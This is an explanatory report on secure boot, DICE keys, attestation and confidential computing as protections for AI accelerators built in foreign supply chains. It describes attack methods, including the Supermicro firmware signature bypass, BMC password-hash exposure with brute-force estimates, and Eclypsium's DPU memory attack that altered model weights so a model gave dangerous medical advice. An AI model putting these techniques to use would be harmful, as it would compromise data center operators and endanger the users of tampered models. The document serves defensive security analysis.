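# Hardware roots of trust and confidential computing for AI chips made in foreign supply chains

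## Why AI chips cannot all be made at home, and what a compensating control is

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU) from Nvidia or Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). Data centers use thousands of them to train models and answer users' requests. No country makes the most advanced accelerators entirely within its borders. An Nvidia GPU has an American design, is manufactured by the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), and uses memory from South Korea, Taiwan or Japan. Someone at each stage could alter the chip or copy something from it.

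A buyer who cannot bring that production home can still demand protections in the chip itself. A hardware root of trust is the small piece of hardware and fixed code that every later security check depends on to work correctly. It lets a chip start only authentic firmware, the low-level software that runs on a chip's own controllers before and beneath the operating system, and it lets an outsider check what the chip is running. Confidential computing protects data while a processor works on it, so an AI company can run a model on somebody else's machine and keep the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, hidden from the machine's operator. How well either protection substitutes for domestic production depends on the stage of the chip's life at which somebody tampers with it.

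### From the drawing to the data center

The chip industry has no agreed list of production stages, as Intel engineer Matthew Areno acknowledged at a 2024 workshop held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reported in *Workshop on Enhancing Security of Devices and Components Across the Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Kuhn and colleagues, 2025). His own list has seven: concept, development, integration, manufacturing, testing, provisioning and deployment. This list is useful for security because it separates testing and provisioning from manufacturing, and different people have access at each stage.

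An Nvidia Blackwell GPU begins with engineers who describe the circuit's logic and use design software to turn that description into a physical layout. This takes a year or longer for a cutting-edge chip, according to *How AI Chips Are Made* by the think tank IAPS. An employee or a network intruder could steal the design at this stage or add a few lines of logic to it. Designers also license ready-made circuit blocks, known as IP cores, from outside vendors. The vendor knows the block far better than the customer does, and a hidden function in a popular block would end up in many companies' chips.

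The finished design files go to the fabrication plant, or fab, and are turned into photomasks, which work like stencils for printing the circuit onto silicon wafers over hundreds of steps. Few people handle the wafers because the process is almost fully automated. The sensitive jobs are those that control the files and masks. Someone in one of these jobs could copy the design or insert a hardware trojan (a deliberate, hidden change to a chip's circuits) that would be in every chip printed from those masks.

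Other companies make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. The model's weights pass through this memory, so a doctored stack could in principle corrupt or record them. Advanced packaging then joins the processor dies and the HBM into one accelerator. A Blackwell data center GPU has two large processor dies and eight HBM stacks, mounted on an interposer, a layer that wires them together. A packaging worker could swap a die or add an extra part, and once the package is sealed, a customer has trouble looking inside without damaging it.

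Testers run the finished chip at extreme temperatures and voltages. They often have privileged connections into the chip, so they could learn how to break into it. They also decide which chips pass, so they could divert rejects for resale. During provisioning, the chip receives its secret keys and certificates. A thief who copies the keys at this step leaves no mark on the chip and could later pass off another device as the genuine one.

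Contract manufacturers put the accelerator on a board and the board in a server. The server also contains a baseboard management controller, a service processor that works independently of the operating system and can install firmware (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, draft NIST publication). Someone at the assembly plant could load altered firmware or solder on an extra component. Freight handlers, warehouse staff and installers could do the same to a server in transit, or replace it. After delivery, the data center's staff have physical access to the server for years.

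Guo and Tomlinson write that data centers source components globally, and that attackers, including states, target servers, accelerators and networking gear to install backdoors, steal intellectual property or prepare sabotage. They say demand for AI hardware has produced a "high-volume, concentrated, and poorly secured supply chain". They point to software incidents, such as the malicious torchtriton package that attackers inserted into the PyTorch framework's supply chain in December 2022, but name no case of a doctored accelerator. Their case on hardware rests on motive and opportunity, which is a reason for precaution but weak evidence about how often such attacks happen.

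### What had moved to the United States by late 2026

Some production of processor dies has moved to the United States. TSMC produced its first Blackwell wafer near Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2025 and has since begun volume production there. But all of those dies still travel about 7,000 miles to Taiwan for packaging, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*. As of early December 2026, TSMC still did all its advanced packaging in Asia, according to Mint's *‘No more wafers’*. Nvidia's partners Foxconn and Wistron have chosen Texas for assembling its AI systems, using GPUs shipped back from Taiwan.

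Several companies plan to fill the gap. The dates in the table come from Tom's Hardware, including the interposer date from its later article *GlobalFoundries to produce silicon interposers for TSMC's CoWoS in the US*. CoWoS is TSMC's family of advanced packaging techniques.

| Step | Planned US plant | Planned start of production |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced packaging | Amkor, Peoria, Arizona | Early 2028 |
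| Advanced packaging | TSMC, Arizona | Before 2029 |
| Packaging of HBM | SK hynix, West Lafayette, Indiana | Second half of 2028 |
| Silicon interposers | GlobalFoundries, Malta, New York | First half of 2028 |

Some of these entries cover less domestic production than they appear to. The Indiana site is a packaging plant, so the memory it packages may still be made abroad. The GlobalFoundries contract covers interposers for CoWoS-S, not the CoWoS-L variant that Blackwell uses, and it excludes bonding and final assembly. The substrates underneath the interposer come mainly from Japan and Taiwan. Intel is the exception among packagers because it already runs advanced packaging at scale in New Mexico. Google has reportedly booked Intel for more than 3 million TPUs in 2028, but Nvidia does not list Intel as a manufacturing partner.

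Tom's Hardware concludes that the whole Blackwell family, and probably the first generation of its successor, Rubin, will reach the end of their product lives before they can be made entirely domestically. The first accelerators that could be made that way should arrive around 2028 or 2029.

TSMC plans to invest $265 billion in 12 American fabrication and packaging facilities, according to the Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). The plan started at $12 billion in 2020. At the December groundbreaking for TSMC's fifth Arizona fab, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that under 2% of the cutting-edge chips Americans use had been made in America, and that the country was heading for 40% and then 50%. Reaching 50% would still leave half of those chips to be made abroad.

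### Why it takes so long, and what a home factory leaves open

TSMC announced the Arizona project in 2020 and broke ground the next year. The first fab entered volume production in late 2024, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026). The second is scheduled to follow in the third quarter of 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC Arizona expansion on Friday*. After each building is finished, the company must still install and tune its equipment. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, reported that TSMC would start moving equipment into the third fab in September 2027 and was still preparing the site for the fourth.

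The know-how to make advanced chips is scarcer than the buildings to make them in. Leading-edge fabrication works close to the scale of individual atoms, and according to the research group Epoch AI, most chip designers would rather send their designs to Taiwan than try to replicate the skill. A designer cannot easily move a finished design to another manufacturer. Engineers design each chip for one manufacturing process, using data that the fab supplies, and changing the process means redoing much of the work. Production also grows only as fast as its slowest step, so an extra fab in Arizona does little for independence while packaging stays in Taiwan.

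Even if all production moved home, the factory would still employ people, some of whom could commit theft or sabotage. Guo and Tomlinson list employees, contractors and administrators among the threats to data centers, and the same reasoning applies to a packaging line in Arizona. The factory would also buy parts and licensed circuit blocks from elsewhere. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* singles out components from China as especially risky but adds that products from other places may be susceptible too. Domestic production has some value because it changes whose law applies and who can vet the staff, but it doesn't show whether a particular chip matches its design.

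For other countries, the foreign suppliers include American companies. Of the AI chip designers that Epoch AI names (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei), all but Huawei are American. A European or Indian buyer of an Nvidia GPU has to trust an American design as well as Taiwanese manufacture, and the packaging would still be foreign to that buyer if it moved to Arizona. The designs are proprietary, and IAPS observes that this makes AI hardware hard for independent researchers to study.

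### What counts as a compensating control

A compensating control is a safeguard that an organization uses when it cannot put a preferred one in place. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* defines a baseline as a predefined set of safeguards that serves as a starting point for protecting a system. An organization may have to drop a baseline safeguard because, for instance, it is technically infeasible, too expensive or harmful to the organization's work. If the organization still needs the protection, it replaces that safeguard with one that offers "equivalent or comparable protection". For example, a small firm without enough staff to split sensitive duties between two people might audit more often.

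NIST attaches conditions:

- The organization picks the substitute from NIST's own catalog, SP 800-53, where it can, and looks elsewhere only if the catalog has nothing suitable.
- It explains why it could not use the original control and how the substitute meets the requirement.
- It assesses the risk that remains, and accepts it.

One missing control may need several substitutes, and NIST adds that nobody should use them to escape a requirement.

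Domestic chip production fits this scheme only loosely. The closest control in the catalog is probably *SA-20*, on custom development of critical components, which CSF Tools reproduces. Under this control, an organization rebuilds a component or has a custom version developed when it probably cannot trust the existing one and no viable safeguard reduces the risk enough. SA-20 is not in the low, moderate or high baseline, so federal agencies do not have to apply it by default.

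For an organization that has no alternative source and chooses not to rebuild, NIST suggests enhanced auditing, limits on access to source code and system utilities, and protection of system and application files against deletion. These controls act on the system around the suspect component, and none would reveal an altered circuit. NIST does not claim in SA-20 that they give equivalent protection, and such a claim would contradict its premise that no adequate safeguard exists. Anyone who offers a root of trust or confidential computing as compensation for a foreign factory therefore has to say which protection a home factory would have given, and against which threat.

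### Theft, sabotage and denial of service

An attacker who gains access to an accelerator can harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. These are the objectives adopted in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending AI companies against the most capable states.

Confidential computing most directly addresses the theft of model weights. IAPS estimates that weights represent investments of hundreds of millions of dollars, and a thief can easily use them. Their size helps the defender a little, because nobody can memorize terabytes and a transfer that large is hard to hide.

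A chip whose results have been sabotaged keeps running but gives wrong answers. A root of trust helps if the saboteur altered the firmware, but it does not check the circuits' arithmetic. Guo and Tomlinson describe an accidental version of the problem, silent data corruption, in which a processor returns an incorrect result without warning. They report that many defective chips pass today's manufacturing tests. If accidental defects can pass, a defect designed to stay hidden could too. They mention software checks, hardware screening and redundancy as defenses against accidental corruption, none of which is part of a root of trust or confidential computing.

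Denial of service means that the work stops. Guo and Tomlinson discuss floods of resource-intensive requests and attacks on power and cooling, and a hidden off-switch in a chip would have the same effect. Neither a root of trust nor confidential computing can keep a machine running when its operator shuts it off. A root of trust also adds a way to fail, because a chip that runs only verified firmware will not start if someone damages that firmware. And if a war or an embargo halts shipments, no feature of the chips already delivered can substitute for a factory at home.

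### The cryptography in brief

A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one bit of the file changes the hash, and with a good hash function nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. NIST's *SP 800-53, Rev. 5* suggests that organizations check firmware against hashes from the developer. For hardware, the same catalog lists hard-to-copy labels, serial numbers and anti-tamper technology. A computer cannot read back and hash circuits etched in silicon the way it can firmware.

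A digital signature shows who approved a file and that the file has not changed since. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. Only the private key can produce the signature, but anyone with the public key can check it. A certificate is a signed document that ties a public key to a named person, company or device. Certificates form chains, in which the key in each certificate is used to check the signature on the next. The chain starts from a key that the checker already trusts, which for an accelerator is usually the manufacturer's.

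Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Computer systems routinely encrypt data at rest on a disk and data in transit across a network. Protecting data in use is harder, because an ordinary processor has to decrypt numbers before it can multiply them, and whoever controls the machine can normally read them then.

The usual answer is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose code and data the machine's operator cannot read or alter. The processor enforces this isolation, even against the operating system. The chip still has to decrypt data to compute on it, so Guo and Tomlinson's statement that data in a TEE "remains encrypted" is slightly imprecise. The secrecy of the weights therefore depends on the chip working as designed. Before releasing the decryption key, the owner of the weights needs evidence of which chip will receive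 it and what firmware that chip has started.

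## How a root of trust starts a chip with authentic firmware

An accelerator's firmware often sits in a separate flash memory chip on the circuit board. The manufacturer can rewrite the flash to fix bugs after the sale, but anyone else with access to the board, or to a controller wired to the flash, can try to rewrite it too. The standard defense is secure boot, a start-up process that begins with code nobody can rewrite. Each stage then checks the signature of the next before running it.

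### The boot sequence

When the chip powers on, it runs a short program from its boot ROM, a read-only memory whose contents are printed into the chip's circuitry. Neither a thief nor the manufacturer can change that program once the chip has left the fab, so any mistake in it is permanent.

The boot ROM needs a public key to check signatures. Manufacturers commonly store the key, or a hash of it, in fuses, which are tiny elements on the chip that can change from 0 to 1 but never back. A hash takes less room, because an RSA public key of a common size needs about 3,072 bits and its SHA-256 hash needs 256. The full key can then be stored in flash beside the firmware, because the boot ROM hashes it and compares the result with the hash in the fuses. If an attacker substitutes another key, the hashes differ and the boot stops.

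Next, the boot ROM copies the first firmware image into memory inside the chip, calculates its hash and checks the manufacturer's signature. It has to copy the image first because, if it checked and ran the image directly from flash, an attacker with a device on the wires between the flash and the chip could supply the genuine image for the check and then a doctored one to run.

If the signature is valid, the boot ROM hands control to the image, which checks the next image in the same way, and so on until all the firmware is running. Because the boot ROM checks only the first image itself, a mistake in one stage's check exposes every stage after it.

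A valid signature shows that the manufacturer once approved an image, but someone may have found a security hole in it since. Suppose version 5 has a hole that version 6 fixes. An attacker could reinstall version 5, because its signature is still valid. To prevent this rollback, the manufacturer puts a security version number in the signed data, and the chip stores a minimum, often as a count of burned fuses. With m fuses burned, the chip accepts version v only if v ≥ m. Burning another fuse raises the minimum permanently. Doing this at every release has drawbacks, because fuses run out and customers may need to return to an older version if the new one causes problems. But the chip will keep accepting version 5 until the minimum is raised to 6.

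The simplest response to a failed check is for the chip to stop booting, but then one bad update could disable thousands of machines in a data center. Designers therefore often keep a second copy of the firmware for the chip to try. They may also provide a recovery mode, in which the operator loads a new image over a management connection. Recovery images need the same signature and version checks as ordinary ones. Otherwise, an attacker could deliberately damage the main copy and use recovery mode to load unauthorized or outdated firmware.

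### Measured boot

Secure boot decides whether firmware may run. Measured boot records what ran. Before starting each component, the system hashes it and adds the hash to a protected register:

new value = H(old value ‖ H(component))

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two values end to end. Software can add to the register but cannot set it to a value of its choice, so malicious code that starts late cannot erase the record of what started before it. Changing any component, or the order of the components, changes the final value. In ordinary servers the register usually belongs to a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a standardized security chip.

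Measured boot relies on signed measurements, while secure boot relies on signed software (Wisehart 2026, *Remote Attestation*). Measured boot can therefore expose a malicious driver with a valid signature, which secure boot would run. It would also expose version 5 in the example above. But recording measurements does not by itself stop any software from running. Someone has to obtain the record through attestation, a signed statement by the chip about its identity and measurements, and know which values to expect. Wisehart's statement that the operator knows the "exact state" of a machine after a reboot is true only of the components that the system measured, and only at the moment it measured them.

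### Nvidia's H100

The H100, the data center GPU that Nvidia sold before Blackwell, uses both methods. It contains several small processors that start before any AI work does. Nvidia has published little about them, and some appear only as boxes in its diagrams. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the boot chain by adding tracing code to Nvidia's open-source kernel driver, intercepting calls from its closed software and comparing the results with Nvidia's patents. The order of the chain comes from an Nvidia engineer's post on a developer forum.

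| Processor | What it verifies | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| CEC1736, a Microchip controller outside the GPU | Firmware of the FSP | The forum post lists it only "if present" |
| Foundation Security Processor (FSP) | Its own firmware, through its boot ROM, then the GSP's first program | Whether it also sets up confidential computing |
| GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the GPU's resources | Its own main firmware | How it starts SEC2 |
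| SEC2, a security processor for confidential computing | Data and commands arriving from the server | The exact steps by which it starts |

On boards with the Microchip controller, two separate pieces of hardware check the FSP's firmware, so if one check is flawed, the other may still catch inauthentic firmware.

The GSP's firmware comes bundled with the Nvidia driver, which runs on the server's main processor. The driver places two images in unprotected system memory: a first program called GSP-FMC and the main firmware, GSP-RM. It then sends the FSP the address of GSP-FMC, along with the program's hashes, public keys and signatures. The FSP copies GSP-FMC and verifies the signature. Once running, GSP-FMC sets aside memory on the GPU, copies GSP-RM there, and then verifies and starts it.

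In this scheme, a corrupted driver could deliver altered firmware images, but it could not sign them. Because the driver also delivers the public keys, the FSP has to compare those keys with something the driver cannot change, such as a hash stored in fuses.

Nvidia's own accounts conflict on which processor switches on confidential computing and performs attestation. In a talk, its engineers said the FSP does both, while its patents describe SEC2 doing both. Gu and colleagues think this makes no difference to security, since both processors lie inside the trusted boundary. That is fair for a customer who already trusts all of Nvidia's hardware, but less helpful to someone trying to work out which firmware failure would break the protection.

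The reconstruction will also go out of date as Nvidia changes its chips. Driver code for the newer Blackwell generation suggests that SEC2 can start the GSP, whereas on the H100 the GSP starts SEC2. Gu and colleagues could watch the driver hand over images and signatures, but they could not inspect the code that checks them because the firmware is closed. Their work supports the claim that the H100 has a chain of checks, but a buyer still has to trust Nvidia that each check is free of mistakes.

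Google's Titan has a similar role to the Microchip controller. It is a small security chip, separate from the TPU, that checks a server's firmware before the main processor starts. A Titan on the board is good evidence that the server's start-up firmware is checked, but not that a TPU in that server checks its own. Titan's design is private to Google, unlike that of OpenTitan, an open-source root of trust.

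### A server in a warehouse

Suppose an H100 server spends a week in a warehouse on its way to a customer. Someone opens the case, clips a programming device onto a flash chip and writes altered GPU firmware. When the customer turns the server on, the GPU does not run the firmware because it no longer matches its signature. The intruder has not gained control of the server, but has disabled it at least until someone restores the firmware.

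Suppose the intruder also has a copy of the manufacturer's private signing key. The intruder can then give the altered firmware a valid signature, and every chip whose fuses match that key will accept it, so one theft could compromise a whole product line. Manufacturers can reduce the risk by keeping the key in tamper-resistant hardware and requiring several employees to approve each signature. They can also burn hashes of spare keys into the chip, so that they can retire a stolen key and switch to another. But the server in the warehouse is switched off and will not receive the order to retire the stolen key. Measured boot can still expose the altered firmware, because its hash differs from that of the official release, provided that the intruder cannot also sign a false list of expected hashes.

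A manufacturer cannot patch a flaw in the boot ROM of chips it has already sold. Suppose the ROM reads an image's length from flash before it checks the signature, and fails to reject a length too large for its working memory. An oversized image could then overwrite that memory and run the attacker's code before the signature check. Measured boot may not help either, since the attacker's code would run before the first trustworthy measurement.

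Mistakes of this kind occur in the updatable code that checks firmware. Researchers at the security firm Binarly found two in the firmware of server maker Supermicro's management controllers, as reported in PurePC's *Hakerzy mogą zainfekować płyty główne serwerów Supermicro nieusuwalnymi wirusami*. A Supermicro firmware image contains a table that lists which regions the signature covers. The researchers placed their own table ahead of the original, moved the signed regions and added malicious ones, and the image still passed the signature check. This bypassed a fix that Supermicro had already issued for an earlier flaw. Supermicro patched both new flaws, though the researchers doubted that this would close every route. Binarly has since announced two more flaws that let an attacker install malicious firmware, and none of these attacks required a stolen key.

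### The board's management processor

The Supermicro flaws were in the baseboard management controller (BMC), the server's service processor. A BMC has its own firmware and may have its own start-up checks, but the H100's boot chain does not cover it. An intruder in the warehouse who finds the GPU well protected could attack the BMC instead. A remote attacker could also target it, since administrators reach BMCs over a network.

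Nvidia's DGX servers had a flaw of this kind. According to Vulners' *CVE-2022-42275*, the BMC let software on the server bypass secure boot protections and write, without logging in, to the flash that holds the server's start-up firmware. The flaw affected all BMC firmware before version 00.19.07. In *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*, Nvidia's security researchers report 18 vulnerabilities in BMC firmware used in data centers and nine working exploits.

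*DEFCON34 LightsOut*, a set of slides by the security researcher HD Moore, dates that to 2023 and also lists a 2019 project in which a researcher read a server's main memory from its BMC. At the DEF CON conference in 2026, Moore presented 123 vulnerabilities in products from eight vendors, most of them still unpatched, as Network World's *Out of band, out of mind* reported. Several let an attacker with no password run code on the server itself. On the internal company networks that Moore's firm sampled, an attacker could already get into about 12% of BMCs without cracking a password, and the new flaws raised that to about a third.

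BMCs are supposed to sit on private networks, but many do not. Moore counted roughly 51,000 that answered from the public internet. Another security company, Lava, used a narrower search and found 36,872, according to Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026). Of those, 24,650 gave out material derived from a password before the visitor had logged in. An attacker can then test guesses against that material for as long as they like. Supermicro's factory passwords are ten capital letters, which allows 26¹⁰, or about 141 trillion, combinations. Lava estimated that eight GPUs could try them all in an hour. It recovered two such passwords at an American GPU server rental company whose policy permitted the test.

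These counts cover all kinds of servers, so they do not give the share of AI clusters at risk. However, the evidence of real attacks is better for BMCs than for doctored accelerators. Help Net Security mentions iLOBleed, malware that infects the firmware of one maker's BMCs and that earlier research linked to destructive attacks. PurePC reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA has also, for the first time, added a BMC flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit.

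### The Eclypsium and Nvidia demonstration

On October 29, 2026, the security company Eclypsium published a demonstration of what an attacker in this position could do to an AI model. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026) presents it as a joint effort with Nvidia. The researchers attacked a model running on an Nvidia platform but say other makers' hardware is vulnerable to the same approach.

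The attacker generally needs to be on a network with access to the BMC or to a data processing unit (DPU), a chip that handles networking, storage and security tasks for a server. Certain security settings must also be off. Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, a CNN report, describes both conditions. From the DPU, the attacker can use direct memory access, which lets devices read and write a server's memory without going through its main processor. The attack takes less than a minute, and the model's user sees nothing unusual.

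Eclypsium's researchers used it to change the model's weights. In one test, the altered model gave a far higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In another, a model on the tampered hardware told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to the hospital. Eclypsium also warns that an attacker could make a subtle change that biases a coding model toward insecure code, for example by "weakening certificate validation" (Geller, 2026, *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*).

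Secure boot finishes before the attack begins, and so does an operator's check of the weights file's hash before loading, so neither prevents the attack. *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (International Business Times, 2026) quotes Eclypsium, which calls the result an "integrity gap" between what the machine loaded and what is producing the answers.

The attacker still has to take over the DPU or BMC first. The talk *bootkit in front of a bootkit*, by Eclypsium researcher Lyakhov, shows one way to do this. Lyakhov used a flaw to bypass secure boot on Nvidia's BlueField-3 DPU, installed malware that starts before the DPU's operating system, and launched a memory attack on the server from there.

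An Nvidia spokesperson told CNN that strong memory access protections can block the attack. The usual protection is an input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), hardware that limits which parts of memory each device can reach. Eclypsium agreed that defenses exist but said their effectiveness "depends on how they are configured and used". Nvidia called the scenarios "hypothetical" and said they contained nothing new to the industry. Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware security instructor who reviewed the work for CNN, considered the attacks fundamentally the same as any other direct memory access attack but saw no reason to doubt the results. Dominic Rizzo of the Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit, said solutions have to start "much deeper in the stack".

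The dispute is mostly about how often data centers leave the protections off, and the demonstration includes no figures on that. Both companies also have something to sell. Eclypsium markets a product that checks the firmware of GPUs, BMCs and other parts of AI servers, and says that buyers blindly trust this equipment to arrive secure. In a technical blog post, Nvidia promotes its BlueField DPUs as a security layer and says that attackers cannot tamper with or bypass the policies they enforce. Lyakhov's bypass makes that claim hard to accept in general, although it concerned BlueField-3, and Nvidia is building BlueField-4 into its Vera Rubin systems. A buyer who relies on a GPU's secure boot should ask for the same checks on the DPU and BMC, and confirm that the memory protections are on before loading any weights.

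## How a chip proves what it is before it receives model weights

An AI company that sends its weights to a customer's data center cannot inspect the GPUs there. The operator could have installed a counterfeit, or a genuine GPU with firmware that copies whatever it loads. Secure boot would stop the altered firmware, but the company has only the operator's word that the machine uses it. The company needs an attestation signed with a key that exists only in one genuine chip, and that key has to originate in the factory.

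### A secret set at the factory

During provisioning, each chip gets a unique device secret (UDS), a long random number that no other chip has. The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024), an industry standard known as DICE, sets rules for protecting and using this secret. Only the DICE engine, which runs right after the chip resets, may read it. The engine must then block access to the secret and erase any leftover copy from memory before starting other firmware. If the chip's debug port is on, any attempt to read the secret must fail or return an unrelated value. That rule matters at a contract test plant, where staff may connect to chips through such ports.

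The chip calculates a pair of keys from the secret, and an authority signs a certificate for the public one. Google's *Open Profile for DICE*, which fills in details that the standard leaves open, allows three ways to arrange this:

- A controlled facility generates the secret and its certificate in advance, and the factory loads both onto the device. The facility is supposed to delete its copy of the secret.
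- The chip combines random data of its own with random data from the factory, at least 256 bits of each. The factory reads out the public key, and a certificate authority installed there signs a certificate for it.
- The chip makes its secret in the same way, but the manufacturer only records a hash of the public key. An online authority issues the certificate later, on request, if the manufacturer confirms that the hash is on its list.

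If a facility generates a chip's secrets in advance, anyone who keeps a copy can impersonate the chip, but if the chip contributes random data of its own, a worker who copies the factory's part still lacks the rest. Even then, whoever controls the certificate authority or the manufacturer's list could add the key of a fake chip. A buyer worried about a foreign plant should therefore ask where the signing takes place as well as where the secret comes from.

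### Keys that change with the firmware

The UDS identifies the chip but carries no information about its firmware. DICE therefore mixes it with a measurement of the first program that will run, F:

S₀ = HMAC(UDS, H(F))

H is a hash function. HMAC is a keyed hash, which nobody can calculate without the key, here the UDS. The result, S₀, is a new secret that the DICE engine passes to F. The manufacturer may instead use a plain hash of the two values together, though the standard says HMAC protects the UDS better. With either method, someone who learns S₀ cannot work backward to the UDS.

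In Google's profile, each program then does the same for the next one, using its own secret in place of the UDS:

Sₙ₊₁ = KDF(Sₙ, H(inputs for the next program))

The key derivation function (KDF), which can be HMAC, takes as inputs the next program's code, its configuration, the authority whose keys secure boot accepts, the operating mode (such as normal or debug) and an optional hidden value. Before the next program starts, the current one must destroy its secret or lock it away.

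Suppose that F starts the chip's main firmware, which again has a flawed version 5 and a fixed version 6. If the code is the only input and the chip uses HMAC at both steps, the secrets are:

- Version 5: S₁ = HMAC(S₀, H(version 5))
- Version 6: S₁ = HMAC(S₀, H(version 6))

S₀ is the same in both cases because F has not changed. The two versions have different hashes, so S₁ differs, and the key pair that the chip derives from S₁ differs too. F signs a certificate that contains the new public key and the hash of the firmware it is about to start.

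An attacker who reinstalls version 5 can't calculate version 6's secret. The attacker can easily find version 6's hash, but the calculation also requires S₀, which F erased before version 5 started. If the manufacturer later patches F, S₀ changes, which changes S₁ even if the main firmware stays at version 6. Electronic Design's *TCG Rolls the DICE for Automotive Security* describes the same effect, in which changing one layer gives every later layer a new secret.

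Legitimate updates also change the keys, so data the chip encrypted under its old key would become unreadable. Google's profile avoids this by using a second secret for stored data that does not depend on the code or configuration. This secret stays the same after an update, but also after an attacker replaces the firmware, so the chip needs secure boot to keep unauthorized code from accessing it.

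Altered firmware also gets a working key, but its certificate contains a different hash. As with measured boot, somebody outside the chip has to know which hash to expect.

### Checking an Nvidia GPU

Nvidia's H100 has a similar arrangement. According to Gu and colleagues, it combines a secret in its fuses with firmware measurements to produce the attestation key it uses to sign reports. The verifier, the software that checks a report, can run as an online service at Nvidia or inside the customer's confidential virtual machine, whose memory is encrypted and isolated from the host.

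The verifier starts the check with a challenge, a random number (32 bytes in the system Intel (2026) documents) that the GPU must include in its signed report. Without the challenge, an operator could save a report from when the GPU was in good order and present it again after installing different firmware.

The verifier also follows a chain of five certificates, from the report up to Nvidia's root certificate, to confirm that the signing key belongs to a real Nvidia GPU.

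| Certificate | What its key signs | Where the verifier gets the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The report | The GPU |
| Device Identity | The Attestation certificate | The GPU |
| Provisioner | The Device Identity certificate | The Nvidia driver |
| Model | The Provisioner certificate | The Nvidia driver |
| Root | The Model certificate and itself | Its own stored copy |

The driver also supplies a root certificate, but the verifier ignores it because a compromised driver could make up a root and a false certificate chain beneath it.

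The verifier checks with an online Nvidia service whether Nvidia has revoked each certificate. In a sample result that Intel published, the GPU's certificate chain expires on December 31, 9999. If someone steals such a GPU's identity, the identity stays valid until Nvidia learns of the theft and revokes it.

The report contains 64 measurement records. Each gives the type of measurement, a size and the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. A separate block identifies the versions of the driver and of the VBIOS, the GPU's start-up firmware. The verifier uses these versions to download Nvidia's files of expected values, known as Reference Integrity Manifests. The manifests have their own signatures and certificate chains, which end in another root certificate that the verifier already stores. The verifier then compares the GPU's measurements with the values the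 manifests allow, and a single mismatch fails the GPU. If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU to accept confidential work.

Intel's sample reports that two Blackwell GPUs each have debugging off, secure boot on, a matching random number, correct measurements and driver version 590.48.01. A single overall field is then set to "true". Someone deciding whether to release weights should check more than that field, because the verifier fetches the expected values for whichever version the GPU reports. An old official version with a known vulnerability could therefore pass, unless Nvidia has revoked the certificate for that version's file of expected values or the owner of the weights requires a minimum version.

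The check also depends on Nvidia's servers. If Nvidia's verification service is down, Intel's service returns an error. Intel also offers a verifier that runs locally, but it still relies on Nvidia for the expected values and the status of certificates. A buyer abroad therefore needs Nvidia's continued cooperation to attest even the GPUs in its own building.

### Why the CPU has to be checked as well

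Intel states that a GPU on its own is not a complete TEE. The driver that sets up the GPU runs on the server's CPU, inside the confidential virtual machine. On the H100, the weights pass through that virtual machine on their way to the GPU, so an attacker who takes it over can read them however well the GPU protects its own memory. Attesting only the CPU is not enough either, because a well-protected virtual machine could send the weights to a counterfeit GPU.

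Intel's service can check the CPU and GPUs together. Software in the virtual machine collects one set of evidence about the CPU and virtual machine and another from up to eight GPUs. Intel verifies the CPU evidence and forwards the GPU evidence to Nvidia. Intel then includes Nvidia's signed result in its own, so the owner of the weights receives both results in one document.

A CPU and a GPU can each pass verification without working together. An operator could take the CPU evidence from one server and the GPU evidence from another, then connect the virtual machine to a third device that has not been checked. Putting the same random number in both reports shows that they are fresh, but a dishonest operator could send that number to machines in two different buildings.

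Encryption keys can link the virtual machine to the attested GPU. When an H100 starts in confidential mode, the driver in the virtual machine and a processor on the GPU agree on a master secret. From it they derive separate keys for the different kinds of traffic between them; Gu and colleagues counted 44. The driver has to confirm that the device at the other end holds the attested GPU's key. Otherwise, an attacker's device could agree on one secret with the driver and another with a genuine GPU, and decrypt everything that passes between them. The owner of the weights cannot watch the driver do this, but can check the CPU's report for a measurement of the software in the virtual machine. That helps if the measurement covers the driver and the program that checked the GPU.

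The owner also needs to confirm that its connection ends inside the attested virtual machine, not just that a genuine one exists somewhere on the network. Secret Network Foundation's *Verification by Default* (2026), a press release for a confidential computing product, describes one way to do this. The attestation includes a fingerprint of the certificate that the virtual machine uses for its encrypted connection, and the owner checks that fingerprint.

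### Following a model to a customer's data center

A key broker is a service that holds the decryption key for a model and decides who may have it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by an AI security company and the maker of the Claude models, sets out how a broker could work with attested hardware:

1. The model's owner encrypts the weights. The encrypted copy can then sit in ordinary cloud storage or on the customer's disks, while the key stays with the broker.
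2. At the customer's data center, a TEE starts, loads the encrypted weights and opens an encrypted connection to the broker. Programs on the untrusted host relay the traffic.
3. The TEE sends the broker an attestation that contains a temporary public key.
4. The broker checks the attestation, encrypts the decryption key with the temporary public key and sends it back. Only the TEE has the private key that can open it.

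If the host substituted its own public key in step 3, the signature on the attestation would no longer be valid. Recording every message would not give the host the decryption key either.

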